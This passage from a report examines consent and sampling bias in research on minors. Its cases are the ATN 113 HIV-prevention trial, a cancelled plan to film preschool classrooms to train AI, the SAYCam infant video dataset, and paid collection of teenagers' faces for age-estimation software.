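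The investigators' attitudes differed just as much. In *Moral conflict and competing duties*, staff at seven sites described serious conflict over the protocol, and only two of those sites received approval, compared with five of the six sites with little or no conflict. Investigators with doubts may have argued less hard for approval, but the interviews took place after the rulings, so a refusal could also have led people to remember their doubts as stronger.

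These decisions determined which teenagers could be in the data. The trial enrolled participants in six cities, and boys at the same risk could not join in cities where the board had refused to approve it. An investigator at one refused site opened a PrEP clinic for minors instead, so teenagers there could take the drug but did not contribute to the evidence about it.

Recruitment was still difficult even though the teenagers did not need a parent's permission. The researchers screened 2,864 people, found 260 eligible and enrolled 78, or 30% of those eligible. *Preventing HIV among adolescents with oral PrEP* reports that recruiting minors took more time than recruiting the 18- to 22-year-olds in a companion study. Even when teenagers do not need permission, they may not want to take a pill every day or travel to a clinic.

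### What the researchers put in a parent's place

Unlike a waiver under 46.408(c), self-consent does not oblige the board to require a substitute protection, because the law treats the participant as an adult. The network still added several protections. Staff had to explain the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits in person, obtain written consent, and then use a questionnaire to check that the teenager understood before deciding whether he was eligible. Every participant had a counselling session on reducing risk before his first pill and regular tests for HIV and other infections afterwards. An outside board reviewed the safety data every six months.

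Some sites added their own safeguards. One hired a consultant to help rewrite the consent form in language teenagers could relate to, and offered staff support to anyone who wanted to tell an adult. Investigators at another said they would have enrolled only teenagers who seemed mature enough. A weakness of this safeguard is that the people judging maturity also needed participants.

### Whether a teenager can decide

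The best-known evidence on minors' capacity to consent comes from a Dutch study, *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers recruited 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Each was eligible for one of thirteen real studies, ten of them randomised trials, in fields such as cancer and allergy. The researchers assessed them with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, a 15- to 20-minute interview. The interviewer explains the study, then scores the patient's ability to understand the information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice.

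The scores agreed well with a reference judgement of each child's competence. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* reports that children younger than about 9.6 years were probably not competent and those older than about 11.2 probably were, with an uncertain group in between. It argues that consent should replace assent from the age of twelve.

On these figures, a 15-year-old is well past the threshold. But a parent had consented for all the Dutch children, so the team tested no one who was deciding alone or without a parent's knowledge. This limits how far the results apply to ATN 113. The interview also measures how a child thinks while an interviewer goes through the facts, and is less informative about how the child would resist a persuasive friend.

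Smaller studies have been less encouraging. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes a German team that gave the same interview to 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention deficit or oppositional disorders. Clinicians judged all of them competent, but none was competent according to the interview. Although the sample was very small and the children were younger than the ATN 113 participants, the result is still a reason not to rely on a clinician's impression of maturity.

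In early 2016, Knopf, Ott and colleagues surveyed 58 former participants in ATN 113 and its companion study, 14 of whom had been minors when they joined (*Minors' and young adults' experiences of the research consent process*). Almost all said that they had been well informed and had volunteered freely. Yet 93% agreed that researchers in a study always aim to fit the care to each participant's needs, when in fact a trial follows a protocol written to answer a question. Only 10% thought it possible to take part and gain nothing. Since most of those surveyed were adults when they enrolled, this is poor evidence against minors in particular. It is better evidence that people can feel well informed about a study and still misunderstand it.

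A teenager who understands a trial may also be unable to foresee what will happen to the data. The ATN 113 records cover sexual partners, drug use, sex for money and HIV status, at an age when few people know what work they will do or whom they will marry. The Dutch interview could test only whether a child understood risks that someone had just explained, not uses of the data that nobody had thought of yet.

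This objection is strong, but it applies to adults too. A parent who gives permission to collect a child's DNA in the ABCD study cannot foresee its uses any better, so the objection is a weak reason to let parents decide. It does support limiting secondary use and asking participants again when they turn 18. Some older teenagers, when asked, do consider how sensitive their data are and what good the research might do. *Sources of potential bias*, a paper on linking school surveys to other records, cites interviews in which British 17- to 19-year-olds weighed both before deciding about linkage.

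### What opt-in permission does to a sample

ATN 113 had no arm with parental permission, so it provides no evidence on how requiring permission changes a sample. That evidence comes mostly from school surveys, where researchers have used both opt-in and opt-out permission.

*The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (Liu, Cox and colleagues, 2017) pooled 15 studies with 104,074 children. Opt-in studies had lower response rates than opt-out studies, and their samples had more girls, younger children and fewer African Americans. Children in opt-out studies reported more substance use. The summary reports these results as Z values, such as 3.05 for response and 3.07 for substance use. A larger Z value means that chance alone would be less likely to produce the difference. Because Z values grow with the number of children as well as the size of the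 difference, these results are evidence that the differences exist but don't show how large they are.

Other studies have found much lower response rates when parents must opt in. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite a pooled analysis of 11 studies in which 30–60% of children took part under opt-in permission and 90–100% under opt-out. A more recent analysis of 38 studies of mental health screening in schools found rates of 55–58% under opt-in and 90–96% under opt-out.

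Opt-in permission excludes many children whose parents would have agreed but never got round to returning the form. *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* cites an older study that followed up parents who had not returned a form and found that failure to return it was about ten times as likely to mean agreement as refusal.

It is less clear whether opt-in permission loses the children at highest risk. Koning and van der Rijst studied 691 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 who had answered an alcohol survey under opt-out permission. A year later the school switched to opt-in, and 352 of them (50.9%) took part. Those who dropped out drank more on average, but drinking did not predict dropping out in the statistical models. Age and sex mattered most, and girls were more likely to drop out, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Koning and van der Rijst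 concluded that the missing pupils were not particularly an at-risk group. They could not separate pupils whose parents gave no permission from those aged 16 or over who declined for themselves, so some of the age effect is probably the pupils' own choice.

The school made the switch because of the GDPR. The paper quotes Article 8, which covers online services that rely on consent. A survey that pupils fill in during class is not obviously such a service, so the school may have lost half its sample through a broad reading of the law.

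*Innovative Approaches to Obtain Minors' Consent for Biomedical HIV Prevention Trials* describes mistrust of researchers among Black Americans, rooted in a history of mistreatment. It also describes a study in which Black parents said this history might make parents less willing to enroll a child. A parent who withholds permission out of mistrust may be making a reasonable decision, but the dataset still ends up with fewer Black children.

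### A worked example

Selection bias is a difference between the people in a dataset and the population they are meant to represent, caused by how they were included. The invented numbers below show how requiring parental permission can produce it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 have some trait, such as being gay or having suicidal thoughts. Researchers ask for opt-in permission and get it for 70% of the 800 teenagers without the trait (560) and 40% of the 200 with it (80). The trait's share falls from 20% of the original group to 12.5% of the sample (80 of 640).

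Suppose a developer trains a model on the 640 to estimate, from survey answers, how likely a teenager is to have the trait. The model will underestimate that likelihood. If permission depended only on the trait, the model's estimate of each teenager's odds (the chance of having the trait divided by the chance of not having it) will be 40/70 of the true value. A teenager whose answers imply an even chance has odds of 1, but the model will give odds of 4/7, a chance of about 36%. If a clinic offers help to everyone the model rates at 50% or more, it will miss all those whose true chance is between 50% and about 64%. Testing the model on held-out members of the same sample would not reveal the error, because permission skewed that group in the same way.

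Weighting, which the ABCD analysts use, corrects for the missing teenagers only if the 80 resemble the 120 who are missing. If the researchers know that the true share is 20%, they can count each of the 80 as 2.5 people and each of the 560 as about 1.43, which restores the totals of 200 and 800. But if the trait is being gay, the 80 are likely to be the ones whose parents know and are willing to sign. Weighting then counts teenagers from accepting families more heavily and still leaves out those whose parents would have thrown them out.

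The researchers also need a source for the 20% figure, and the usual census data do not record such traits. Suppose they use a school survey that reaches all 1,000 teenagers, but half of those with the trait conceal it out of the same fear that keeps teenagers out of the study. The survey finds 100, or 10%. Weighting the sample to match would lower the share with the trait from 12.5% to 10%, further from the true 20%.

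Such concealment does happen. In a study of 12- to 17-year-olds cited in *Observational research with adolescents*, only 1% would report suicidal thoughts if researchers said they would tell parents, fewer than when researchers promised confidentiality.

### The case for asking parents anyway

Someone who wants parents involved can accept all of this arithmetic and still object. A representative sample is good for science and for later patients, but that does not entitle researchers to recruit a 15-year-old without his parents' knowledge.

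Pressure to enrol is one reason to involve a parent. The protocol had recruiters approach teenagers in coffee houses, gay youth centres and clinics, and recruiters could also use social networking and dating apps. Sites paid participants $50 to $75 a visit. Thirteen of the 78 had at some time been paid for sex, so some of them needed money. The adult who explained the study worked for the people running it. A parent is usually the only adult in the conversation who gains nothing if the boy enrols and has a duty to refuse if the study looks wrong for him.

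Parents also know things that a clinic does not, such as a family history of kidney disease or whether their son ever finishes a course of antibiotics. This knowledge mattered in the trial, where drug tests showed a protective level of PrEP in 54% of participants at week 4 and 22% at week 48. Three participants became infected with HIV, and their samples suggested that they had been taking fewer than two pills a week. Participants mostly blamed missed doses on being away from home, being busy or forgetting. A parent who knew about the pill could have helped with each of these problems, though no one tested this. Participants without protective levels were more likely to worry that others would see the pills and assume they had HIV, and telling a parent might have made that worry worse.

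Another argument for requiring parental permission is the family's authority. Several investigators were uncomfortable imagining parents sitting in the hospital with a son who had developed kidney failure as a participant. One told the interviewers for *Moral conflict and competing duties* of feeling accountable to parents who are "trying to do what's in the best interest for their kids", and was relieved when the board refused. On this view, parents cannot fulfill their responsibility to raise a child if other adults may enroll him in medical research without telling them. The argument does not assume that parents would make a better decision than the teenager.

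All three reasons assume that the parent would use the information for the boy's good. Most participants had not been thrown out of their homes, and a defender of parental permission can fairly object to a rule designed around those who had. Supporters of self-consent can reply that researchers cannot reliably tell the families apart in advance. Writing to a hostile parent is also the worse mistake because it cannot be undone, whereas a son can still tell a supportive parent later.

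Participants' later actions give that reply some support. Knopf and colleagues interviewed only about five people who had joined the trial as minors. All had eventually told their parents, and none reported harm, although one mother was upset that her son had acted without her permission. At one site many teenagers consulted their families before deciding, and a boy whose mother objected did not join. Follow-up surveys of participants would not include him, so they may understate how often parents influenced the decision.

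Investigators at three sites without approval wanted to compromise by letting each teenager choose whether to formally involve a parent. A vaginal microbicide trial in South Africa had used a similar approach, in which girls of 16 and 17 consented for themselves and could also ask for a parent's permission, but a parent's refusal was not binding. This option helps teenagers who have a parent they trust, but the most isolated teenagers still have to decide alone.

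*Reaching Out to Adolescents at High Risk of HIV Infection in Brazil* describes a later study of PrEP in three cities, each of which followed a different local court decision. In Belo Horizonte a parent had to sign for anyone under 18, and in São Paulo a judge waived the requirement. In Salvador a parent had to sign unless the team's psychologist and social worker judged that the teenager's family ties had broken down, or that he faced violence at home over his sexuality. The psychologist and social worker were trained to make that decision, but they worked for the study.

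## Cameras in preschool classrooms to train AI

Researchers at the University of Washington planned to have preschool teachers wear cameras in class and to develop AI models from the footage. Parents objected, and the university had dropped the plan by the time Cox (2026) reported it in May in *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* for 404 Media, a technology news site. In the HIV-prevention trial, each teenager decided for himself, and one boy's refusal did not affect the others. But preschoolers are too young to weigh up a study, and because they share a room, one family's decision affects what researchers can record of the other children.

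### The plan and how it ended

Gail Joseph, a specialist in early childhood education, led the project with the university's Cultivate Learning team. The team would use a small camera worn by the lead teacher, which captured roughly what she saw, a fixed camera in the room, or both. They would record for up to 150 minutes in the morning, on up to four visits in a month, for a total of at most ten hours per classroom. The children would keep to their usual routine.

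The team wanted software that could judge how well teachers interact with children. Staff would score the videos, and the team would use the scores to train models to rate a recording and justify the rating. Teachers would receive a written summary of the observations. The researchers told parents in the form that only their team would train models on the scored videos, but that unnamed cloud-based AI services might also process the footage.

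Such a tool could be useful because many preschool teachers have nobody to observe and advise them. The same team is developing a wearable system to coach teachers as they work, according to Cultivate Learning's *SABOL Vision Lab*. It is unclear whether the classroom footage was for that system.

It is also unclear who funded the research. Faith Boninger, co-director of the National Education Policy Center, read sections of the form for Cox and asked who was paying, who might receive the data and how long the team would keep them. University spokespeople did not name a funder in their published statements. The Gates Foundation funded a related project, reported in *Opening the Classroom Door* (Gerard, Syed and Nakamura, 2025), that used selected videos from a Boston University researcher's existing library to evaluate AI for observing preschool classrooms. Reusing old videos avoids filming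 more children, but the parents of the children in them may never have expected that use.

The university ended the study because of parents' early responses. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows*, university spokesperson David Rey said the team was still looking for sites when the study ended, so it probably never filmed a class.

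### Opt-in or opt-out

Cox initially reported that the program was opt-out. 404 Media's revised article attributes that interpretation to one parent and adds the university's reply that a classroom could take part only with permission for every child. Rey said the team would exclude the whole class if any parent did not give permission.

The form could be read as asking parents either to opt in or to opt out. The researchers asked for "your permission", but they also told parents that they could decline or withdraw at any time, which suggests that children were included unless someone objected. Another spokesperson said families could "opt out". By Rey's account, a single unanswered form would keep the camera out of the room, but under an opt-out rule it would count as permission.

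Whether a missing reply counted as consent or refusal matters most for families who could not read the form. The parent who spoke to Cox said many families at the school were migrants and not native English speakers, yet the school had no forms in their languages. Depending on the rule, the researchers would have filmed some of their children without the parents knowing, or those parents would have unknowingly stopped the project in their classroom.

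A British team, Mills, Watkins and colleagues (2026), describes a similar problem in *Beyond yes or no*. The team worked with more than 600 children aged 3 to 15 on games that teach them about the law. At one school's request, the team translated the consent form into five languages. Few parents returned it, and some of those who did wrote a clear "no". The team was disappointed to lose the children but encouraged that parents had understood enough to refuse.

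The University of Sussex's *Guidance for Conducting Research with Children*, revised in 2025, requires researchers in schools to get opt-in permission by default, and always if the study could worry parents. The university may accept opt-out for ordinary class observation, such as that used in teacher training, if researchers collect no data on individual children. The Washington project resembled teacher observation, but the team also wanted to study how individual children experienced the classroom, so the exception would not have covered it.

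### One refusal in a shared room

If one family in a class of 18 children says no, the researchers can stop filming the whole class, move the child out of the camera's view, or film everyone and hide that child in the footage afterwards.

Stopping altogether, which the university said was its policy, protects the child completely but makes classrooms hard to recruit. If each family independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 18 agree is 0.95 to the power of 18, or about 40%. At 90% it is 15%. At 60%, the top of the range that Koning and van der Rijst cite for opt-in school studies, only about one class in 10,000 would qualify. Parents talk to each other and teachers chase missing forms, so the real figures would be higher. Even so, the researchers would mostly end up with classes where parents trust the school and can read the form.

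Under this policy, a refusing family faces social pressure because its refusal deprives the teacher of feedback and the other families of the chance to take part. Once 17 forms are back, the teacher, who looks after the family's child every day, knows which family has not agreed. Researchers could reduce this pressure by collecting the forms themselves and announcing only that the class will not take part.

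Moving a child whose parents have not given permission lets the filming go ahead, but it can separate the child from the teacher. Staff can set up an activity outside the view of a fixed camera. A camera worn by the lead teacher turns when she does, so the child has to stay away from her to keep out of the picture, possibly for ten hours over the month. During that time the child misses her attention, which is a large part of what preschool offers. A four-year-old who has to play elsewhere may also think it is a punishment, and parents who dislike the filming may give permission to spare their child that.

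If researchers film everyone, they still record the child who refused, and somebody must find that child in each part of the video so that software can cover the face. The parent who spoke to 404 Media said she learned only by questioning staff that researchers would put stickers on children who had opted out, and nobody told her whether the camera would still record them. The stickers would have had no purpose if one refusal excluded the whole class, so the staff may have misunderstood the plan or been describing an earlier one. Privacy International's *Opt-out study involving bodyworn cameras in classrooms to train AI cancelled* also notes this uncertainty.

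Blurring a child's face does not remove the child's voice or anything the teacher says about the child. It also removes information that a model would need to judge how a teacher responds to an upset child. The Washington researchers promised to blur faces "whenever possible" in publications and presentations, which is not the same as blurring the training videos. If refusing only means that the child's face is blurred, a family that refuses is under little social pressure, but it gains so little that some parents will see no point in refusing.

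Withdrawing permission later is even harder. The researchers promised to remove recordings of a child whose parents withdrew, but warned that this might not be possible once they had used the recordings to train a model. A recording of one preschooler is likely to include classmates, so deleting it would also remove data that other families had agreed to give.

### Noticing that a small child objects

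US federal rules set no minimum age for assent, but ethics boards commonly ask for formal assent only from about age 7, the age the National Commission suggested in 1977. For younger children, researchers usually rely on a parent's permission and watch for dissent.

According to a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues, cited by Mills and colleagues, even two-year-olds can show what they want without words, and written assent forms are unsuitable up to age 8. In their own sessions, Mills and colleagues saw children walk away, look unhappy, deal only with certain researchers, or stay in the room and watch without joining in. Silence, hesitation and deliberately silly answers can also be signs of what a child wants. The University of Sussex requires researchers to decide in advance which signs they will look for and how they will respond.

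Most of these signs appear when a researcher asks a child to do something. The Washington team would not have asked the children to do anything new, so they would have had no task to refuse. A child who disliked the camera could have shown it only by hiding, grabbing at the camera, asking the teacher to take it off, or keeping away from her. But preschoolers keep away from teachers for many reasons, such as wanting to play with the building blocks.

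When a camera records continuously, it is unclear who would notice a child's objection. The teacher wearing it is busy with the whole class and stands to receive feedback from the study. Staff who score the videos would see the child's reaction only days or weeks later. A team that took dissent seriously could put an observer in the room with authority to switch the camera off, give the teacher a lens cover that children can ask her to close, and delete the minutes recorded before an objection. However, the deleted minutes would include many of the moments when a child was upset, so a model trained on the remaining video would have too few examples of the difficult interactions that it most needs to assess.

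### Agreement that researchers keep checking

Mills and colleagues argue that researchers should keep checking throughout a study that a child still agrees to take part. At first they asked children of all ages to sign a form, but the children were so eager to start that they signed without question. The team dropped the signature for under-13s and made an "assent mat", a set of illustrated sheets that they went through at the start of every session. Researchers use the sheets to ask whether children are happy to be there, explain how they will record the session, invite questions and tell children that they can stop.

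One child said they were happy to take part, then remembered an unfinished letter to a pen pal, went back to class and rejoined the following week. Others agreed to a video of a play they had made but did not want to appear in it, so the researchers let them perform with puppets from behind a screen. A single yes-or-no question would not have shown that these children objected only to appearing on camera.

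Three schools in the project used opt-out permission, and no parent there opted a child out, perhaps because the schools had strongly endorsed the research. Some children at those schools still chose to sit out sessions or activities. The absence of parental refusals is therefore poor evidence that children are willing to take part.

Children's objections did not always succeed. In one secondary school, many pupils said they did not want to miss sport or art. The researchers began to explain that they could leave, but their teacher told the pupils they had to stay. The researchers gave way to protect their relationship with the school, but excluded everything the group made from their data. A preschool teacher has at least as much authority over her class, and under the Washington plan she would also have worn the camera.

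Mills and colleagues assessed their own method without a comparison group or a count of how many children withdrew. Their examples show children using the chance to refuse, but not how many unwilling children the method misses. Researchers also disagree about whether young children can assent at all. The Dutch researchers who would replace assent with consent from the age of twelve doubt that younger children understand research well enough. Mills and colleagues reply that researchers should adapt their methods to the child.

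Separating the recording from its later use resolves much of this disagreement. A four-year-old can know that she wants the camera off without understanding research, and a teacher could ask her at each of the four visits. But she cannot form a view about training a model on the footage, even if asked repeatedly.

### Asking separately about sharing

Databrary, an online library of research videos about human development, has a template form called *Data Sharing Release* (2020). Researchers who use it ask for permission to share a recording separately from permission to take part, so a family can join a study but keep its video out of the library. They also ask separately whether they may show excerpts in public, for example in a lecture. In the ABCD study, by contrast, parents who let their child take part also agreed to share the data.

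Everyone in the recorded session has to decide whether the recording can be shared. Databrary's template includes a script for children old enough to answer. In it, the researcher tells them they can say no even if their parents say yes, and only a definite yes counts. Databrary does not require researchers to use this wording.

In a classroom, this approach would reduce the effect of one family's refusal on others. If a family objected only to sharing, the class's video would stay out of the library, but the original researchers could still study it. The researchers could also ask about AI training separately. The Washington researchers instead listed model training, published clips, demonstration videos and a restricted dataset as uses within one study.

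Databrary admits only authorised researchers, who must have ethics training and work at an institution with an ethics board. They may not use the material commercially. These limits matter more for video than for most data because researchers can replace a name with a code, but not a face, a voice or the inside of a home. Databrary keeps recordings indefinitely. A parent can revoke permission, but Databrary cannot retrieve what it has already shared. The template includes no step for asking children again when they are older.

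### Three infants and a model that matched words to pictures

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of roughly 500 hours of footage, which Databrary holds. Three infants wore a small headband camera for about two hours a week, from the age of 6 to 8 months until they were about two or two and a half. The cameras recorded ordinary life at home, in cars and outdoors, including nursing, crying and nappy changes.

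The researchers obtained written consent or spoken assent from other people whose faces and voices appeared in the videos, and excluded any video with an identifiable person whose consent or assent they could not get. This is practical in a home with few visitors, but in a preschool class one missing permission could mean excluding most of the footage.

Their response to dissent was weaker. When an infant persistently refused to wear the camera, the adults put it nearby and went on filming. They treated the refusal as an objection to the headband, which is probably right for a baby, but it meant that the baby could not stop the recording. The paper also includes a medical diagnosis that one child received after his recordings ended, which his parents could not have considered when they first agreed to the filming.

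*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of one child's recordings, about 1% of his waking hours, to test a theory of how children learn words. The researchers paired video frames with what adults were saying at the time. One neural network converted each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and words came from the same moment and less alike otherwise.

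The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on shuffled pairs, in which the words no longer matched what the child saw, scored 26.7%, so the original model had learned from the connection between sight and speech. The original model scored only 34.7% on pictures of single objects against a white background, which were unlike anything in the child's videos.

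Other researchers have since reused the recordings. For instance, *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes AI vision models trained on footage from all three infants. The child in the word-learning experiment was seven when Sullivan and colleagues were writing, so he is now about twelve. By the Dutch researchers' measure, he is old enough to make his own decisions about research, but he cannot control the copies that others have already used.

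### How far footage of a few children can generalise

Three infants are enough for some research questions but not others. Vong and colleagues asked whether a simple learning method could pick up any word meanings from what a child sees and hears, and one successful case shows that it can. A tool for rating teachers needs more varied data because it has to work in classrooms its developers have never filmed.

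Vong and Lake (2026) measured how results change from child to child in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. They trained separate models on each SAYCam infant's videos and tested them on 41 kinds of object found in all three children's videos. On new footage of the same child, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Accuracy fell when they tested a model on another child's footage, though it stayed above chance. It fell again, to 28–37%, on objects against white backgrounds. The parents of the child whose model scored lowest often talked about things that were not in view, which gave that model fewer useful examples.

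These differences appeared among three very similar families. All spoke only English, all the mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had siblings during the recordings. Larger samples can also be narrow. The 22 infants in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, another head-camera study, came from middle-class families in one Indiana county, and none regularly attended a daycare centre. In such samples, it is hard to separate the effect of families' willingness to record at home from the effect of where researchers chose to recruit.

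Filming preschools would have reached children whom home recordings miss. Ten hours of video from one classroom, at 30 frames a second, contain more than a million images but show only one lead teacher, so the number of classrooms limits what a model can learn about teachers in general. If nearly all the classes came from schools where every parent returned an English form, the model might associate the habits of English-speaking classrooms with good teaching. Its developers could detect this only by testing it on whole classrooms left out of the training data, including classes where families speak other languages. The university would have had the most trouble recruiting those classes under its all-or-nothing rule, unless it translated the form.

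## Parents paid to film their children's faces for age-checking software

Google collected video of minors by paying parents to film their children at home. TELUS International, a subsidiary of the Canadian telecoms company Telus, recruited the families and offered parents $50, as 404 Media reported in January 2024 in *Google Contractor Pays Parents $50 to Scan Their Childrens' Faces*. Each family filmed separately, so a refusal did not affect other families, whereas it would have in the Washington preschools.

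Parents had to shoot 11 silent videos, each up to 40 seconds long, of a child aged 13 to 17. In some of them the child wore a hat, sunglasses or a face mask. The project's terms listed eyelid shape, skin tone and "facial geometry" (measurements of the face's shape) among the data. The companies also recorded the child's name, gender and date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *To grow biometric datasets, Google and Telus will pay $50 for short*. A Google representative guided parents on a call and checked the child's identification, such as a passport.

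Google said it was exploring ways to help users verify their age and comply with laws around the world. It required parental consent for everyone under 18 but did not mention the teenagers' assent in its statement. The project included no one under 13, the age group that COPPA protects.

The companies could keep the data for as long as the study needed them, up to five years from the recording or the end of the study. Google said participants could have their data deleted at any time. A child filmed at 13 could turn 18 just as the five years ran out, and so might never get to decide as an adult whether Google should keep the videos.

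In 2026 the company, now called TELUS Digital, was again recruiting parents of 13- to 17-year-olds for age-verification work, in the EU, the UK, the US, Brazil, Australia and Canada. This time it asked for the teenager's email address and an identity check of both parent and child, and paid $20 per verified address. TELUS said it would not store the images from the identity check. It did not explain how the addresses would help with age verification. They could plausibly be used to develop software that infers age from an email account's history, which needs examples of accounts known to belong to minors.

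### How software estimates age from a face

Developers train the software on photos of people whose true ages they know. A neural network estimates a person's age from the pixels of a photo. The training program compares the estimate with the true age, adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this over many photos. The identity check in Google's project matters because a wrong birth date would train the network towards a wrong age, and ages that users type in themselves are unreliable.

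The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the software's estimates are too high or too low. If it estimates 16 for a 14-year-old, 15 for a 16-year-old and 20 for a 17-year-old, its errors are 2, 1 and 3 years, so the mean absolute error is 2 years.

Age estimates also change for reasons unrelated to age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, since updated) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran age-estimation software on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The estimates jumped from day to day even when the camera and pose stayed the same, and all six algorithms in the first round tended to overestimate his age by about five years. In another test, estimates changed as a person talked, smiled and took off a pair of glasses.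 This is probably why Google wanted short videos with hats and sunglasses.

Errors near a legal limit do the most harm. If a site has a minimum age of 18, mistaking a 40-year-old for 46 doesn't affect its decision, but mistaking a 16-year-old for 18 lets in someone the law bars. A network trained mostly on adult faces, with few teenagers, may be especially prone to this mistake because it may skew its estimates towards adult ages.

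### A worked example of a safety margin

Suppose a site must exclude people under 18, and its software's guesses for people of any given age form a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The mean absolute error is then about 2.4 years.

If the site admits everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more, about 370 of every 1,000 17-year-olds will get in. Sites can reduce this number by adding a safety margin. Under a policy known as Challenge 25, the site accepts people whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof, such as an identity document. Only about 4 of every 1,000 17-year-olds then get in without other proof. But the site also asks for proof from many adults who are entitled to enter, including about 950 of every 1,000 20-year-olds and 50 of every 1,000 30-year-olds.

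The margin is less effective if the software consistently overestimates some people's ages. If it estimates that one group of girls are two years older than they are, about 23 of every 1,000 girls aged 17 in that group will pass at the threshold of 25, six times as many as without the error.

A margin is also less practical when the limit is 16. A threshold of 23 would give the same seven-year margin, but the site would then ask nearly every 16-year-old for proof of age, and many of them have no identity document. Accurate estimates for teenagers therefore matter more for social media limits than for alcohol sales.

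### How accurate the software is for minors

NIST lets developers submit age-estimation software at any time and tests it on government photos. On one set of visa photos, the lowest mean absolute error for people of all ages fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

The August 2025 update gives results for children, based on about 1.7 million photos from visa applications in Mexico. The table shows the mean absolute error, in years, of the best and the middle-ranked of 33 algorithms at each age.

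| Age | Best algorithm | Middle algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 17 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Errors generally grow with age, probably because babies change quickly and in much the same order, while teenagers go through puberty at different times. Incode had the lowest error for babies, Regula for 10-year-olds and Yoti for 15-year-olds. The test photos were posed and came from one country, and a teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom will be harder to judge. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from US border crossings than on posed photos of the same people.

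Hanaoka and colleagues used photos from US immigration offices to compare results by sex and region of birth. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom Regula's algorithm and the newest of Yoti's three each estimated to be 25 or older.

| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 2% |
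| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |

Regula's and Yoti's algorithms both overestimated girls' ages much more often than boys'. Among boys, those born in West Africa had the highest rates, at 3% for Regula and 4% for Yoti. The larger figures have margins of error of 2 or 3 percentage points, so small gaps may be due to chance, but the gap between East African girls and boys is too big for that. The pattern varies by developer. One of Dermalog's algorithms passed 31% of Eastern European girls and 13% of East African girls.

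The software has improved since. Biometric Update gave Incode's 4.7% as the best Challenge 25 result when NIST published its first report in May 2024. By the May 2026 update, Dermalog had the lowest rate, 1.7%, and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. At 1.7%, a site would still wrongly admit about 1,700 of every 100,000 17-year-olds who tried to enter.

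### Whose faces developers use

NIST publishes much more about the accuracy of age-checking software than developers disclose about the minors in their training data. To enter NIST's tests, a developer signs an agreement and submits encrypted software, and NIST then reports the software's accuracy and computing efficiency. A company choosing a product can see from these reports how often it mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, but not whose faces the developer used for training or whether anyone asked them or their parents for permission. Google's terms became public because TELUS had to advertise for families.

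NIST's test photos raise a similar question about consent, because the families in Mexico supplied them to get visas and had no reason to expect that the US government would use them to test commercial software. This secondary use covers far more children than a project that pays each family is likely to reach. Testing is less intrusive than training, because the developers never receive the photos. But NIST has figures for children only because it could use a government archive instead of asking parents one by one.

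### Age checks create demand for the data that privacy laws restrict

Laws that protect children online increasingly depend on knowing which users are children. Hanaoka and colleagues list seven US states with age-verification laws, including Texas, Utah and Louisiana. A platform that estimates age from faces to enforce the UK's coming ban on social media for under-16s needs software that can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. To build it, a developer needs facial data from many people just above and below the limit, including their exact ages.

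Other laws make those faces hard to collect. Under the GDPR and COPPA, developers may need a parent's agreement, and COPPA's current rules cover biometric data. Canada's Bill C-27, which lapsed before becoming law, would have classified all minors' personal data as sensitive. The restrictions are tightest for the youngest children, yet many online services set their minimum age at 13, and software enforcing that limit has to recognise 11- and 12-year-olds, an age group Google's project did not include.

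Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*, makes a related objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. The act, a Senate bill, would make AI companies adopt special privacy rules for children. Daly argues that it and three other bills under consideration at the time would require more data collection. To treat children differently, a company has to find out which users are children, so it has to check adults too.

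Filming children to train age-checking software is less self-defeating than it first looks, because a developer needs a limited number of minors to train software that can then check millions of people. Estimating age also does not require identifying anyone. Face recognition compares two photos to see whether they show the same person, while an age check needs only one photo, which the service can delete immediately. Much depends on whether services actually delete it. Developers could also film fewer children by sharing one dataset collected with permission, although a shared collection of children's faces would be more attractive to thieves.

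### Should a parent be paid?

The companies gain from these recordings, so it seems fair to pay families who spend an evening making them. People who scrape children's photos from the web neither ask the families nor pay them, whereas a company that offers money at least has to find the parents, describe the project and let them refuse.

Payment may also make the data more varied. TELUS said it was targeting "various combinations of demographics", and the differences in NIST's results are a good reason to do so. An unpaid appeal would mostly attract parents with spare time and some trust in Google. Payment attracts other parents too, but most strongly those who need the money. The project still excluded any child without identification or a private place to film. Even a varied dataset may not produce equal accuracy, as Li and colleagues found with brain scans.

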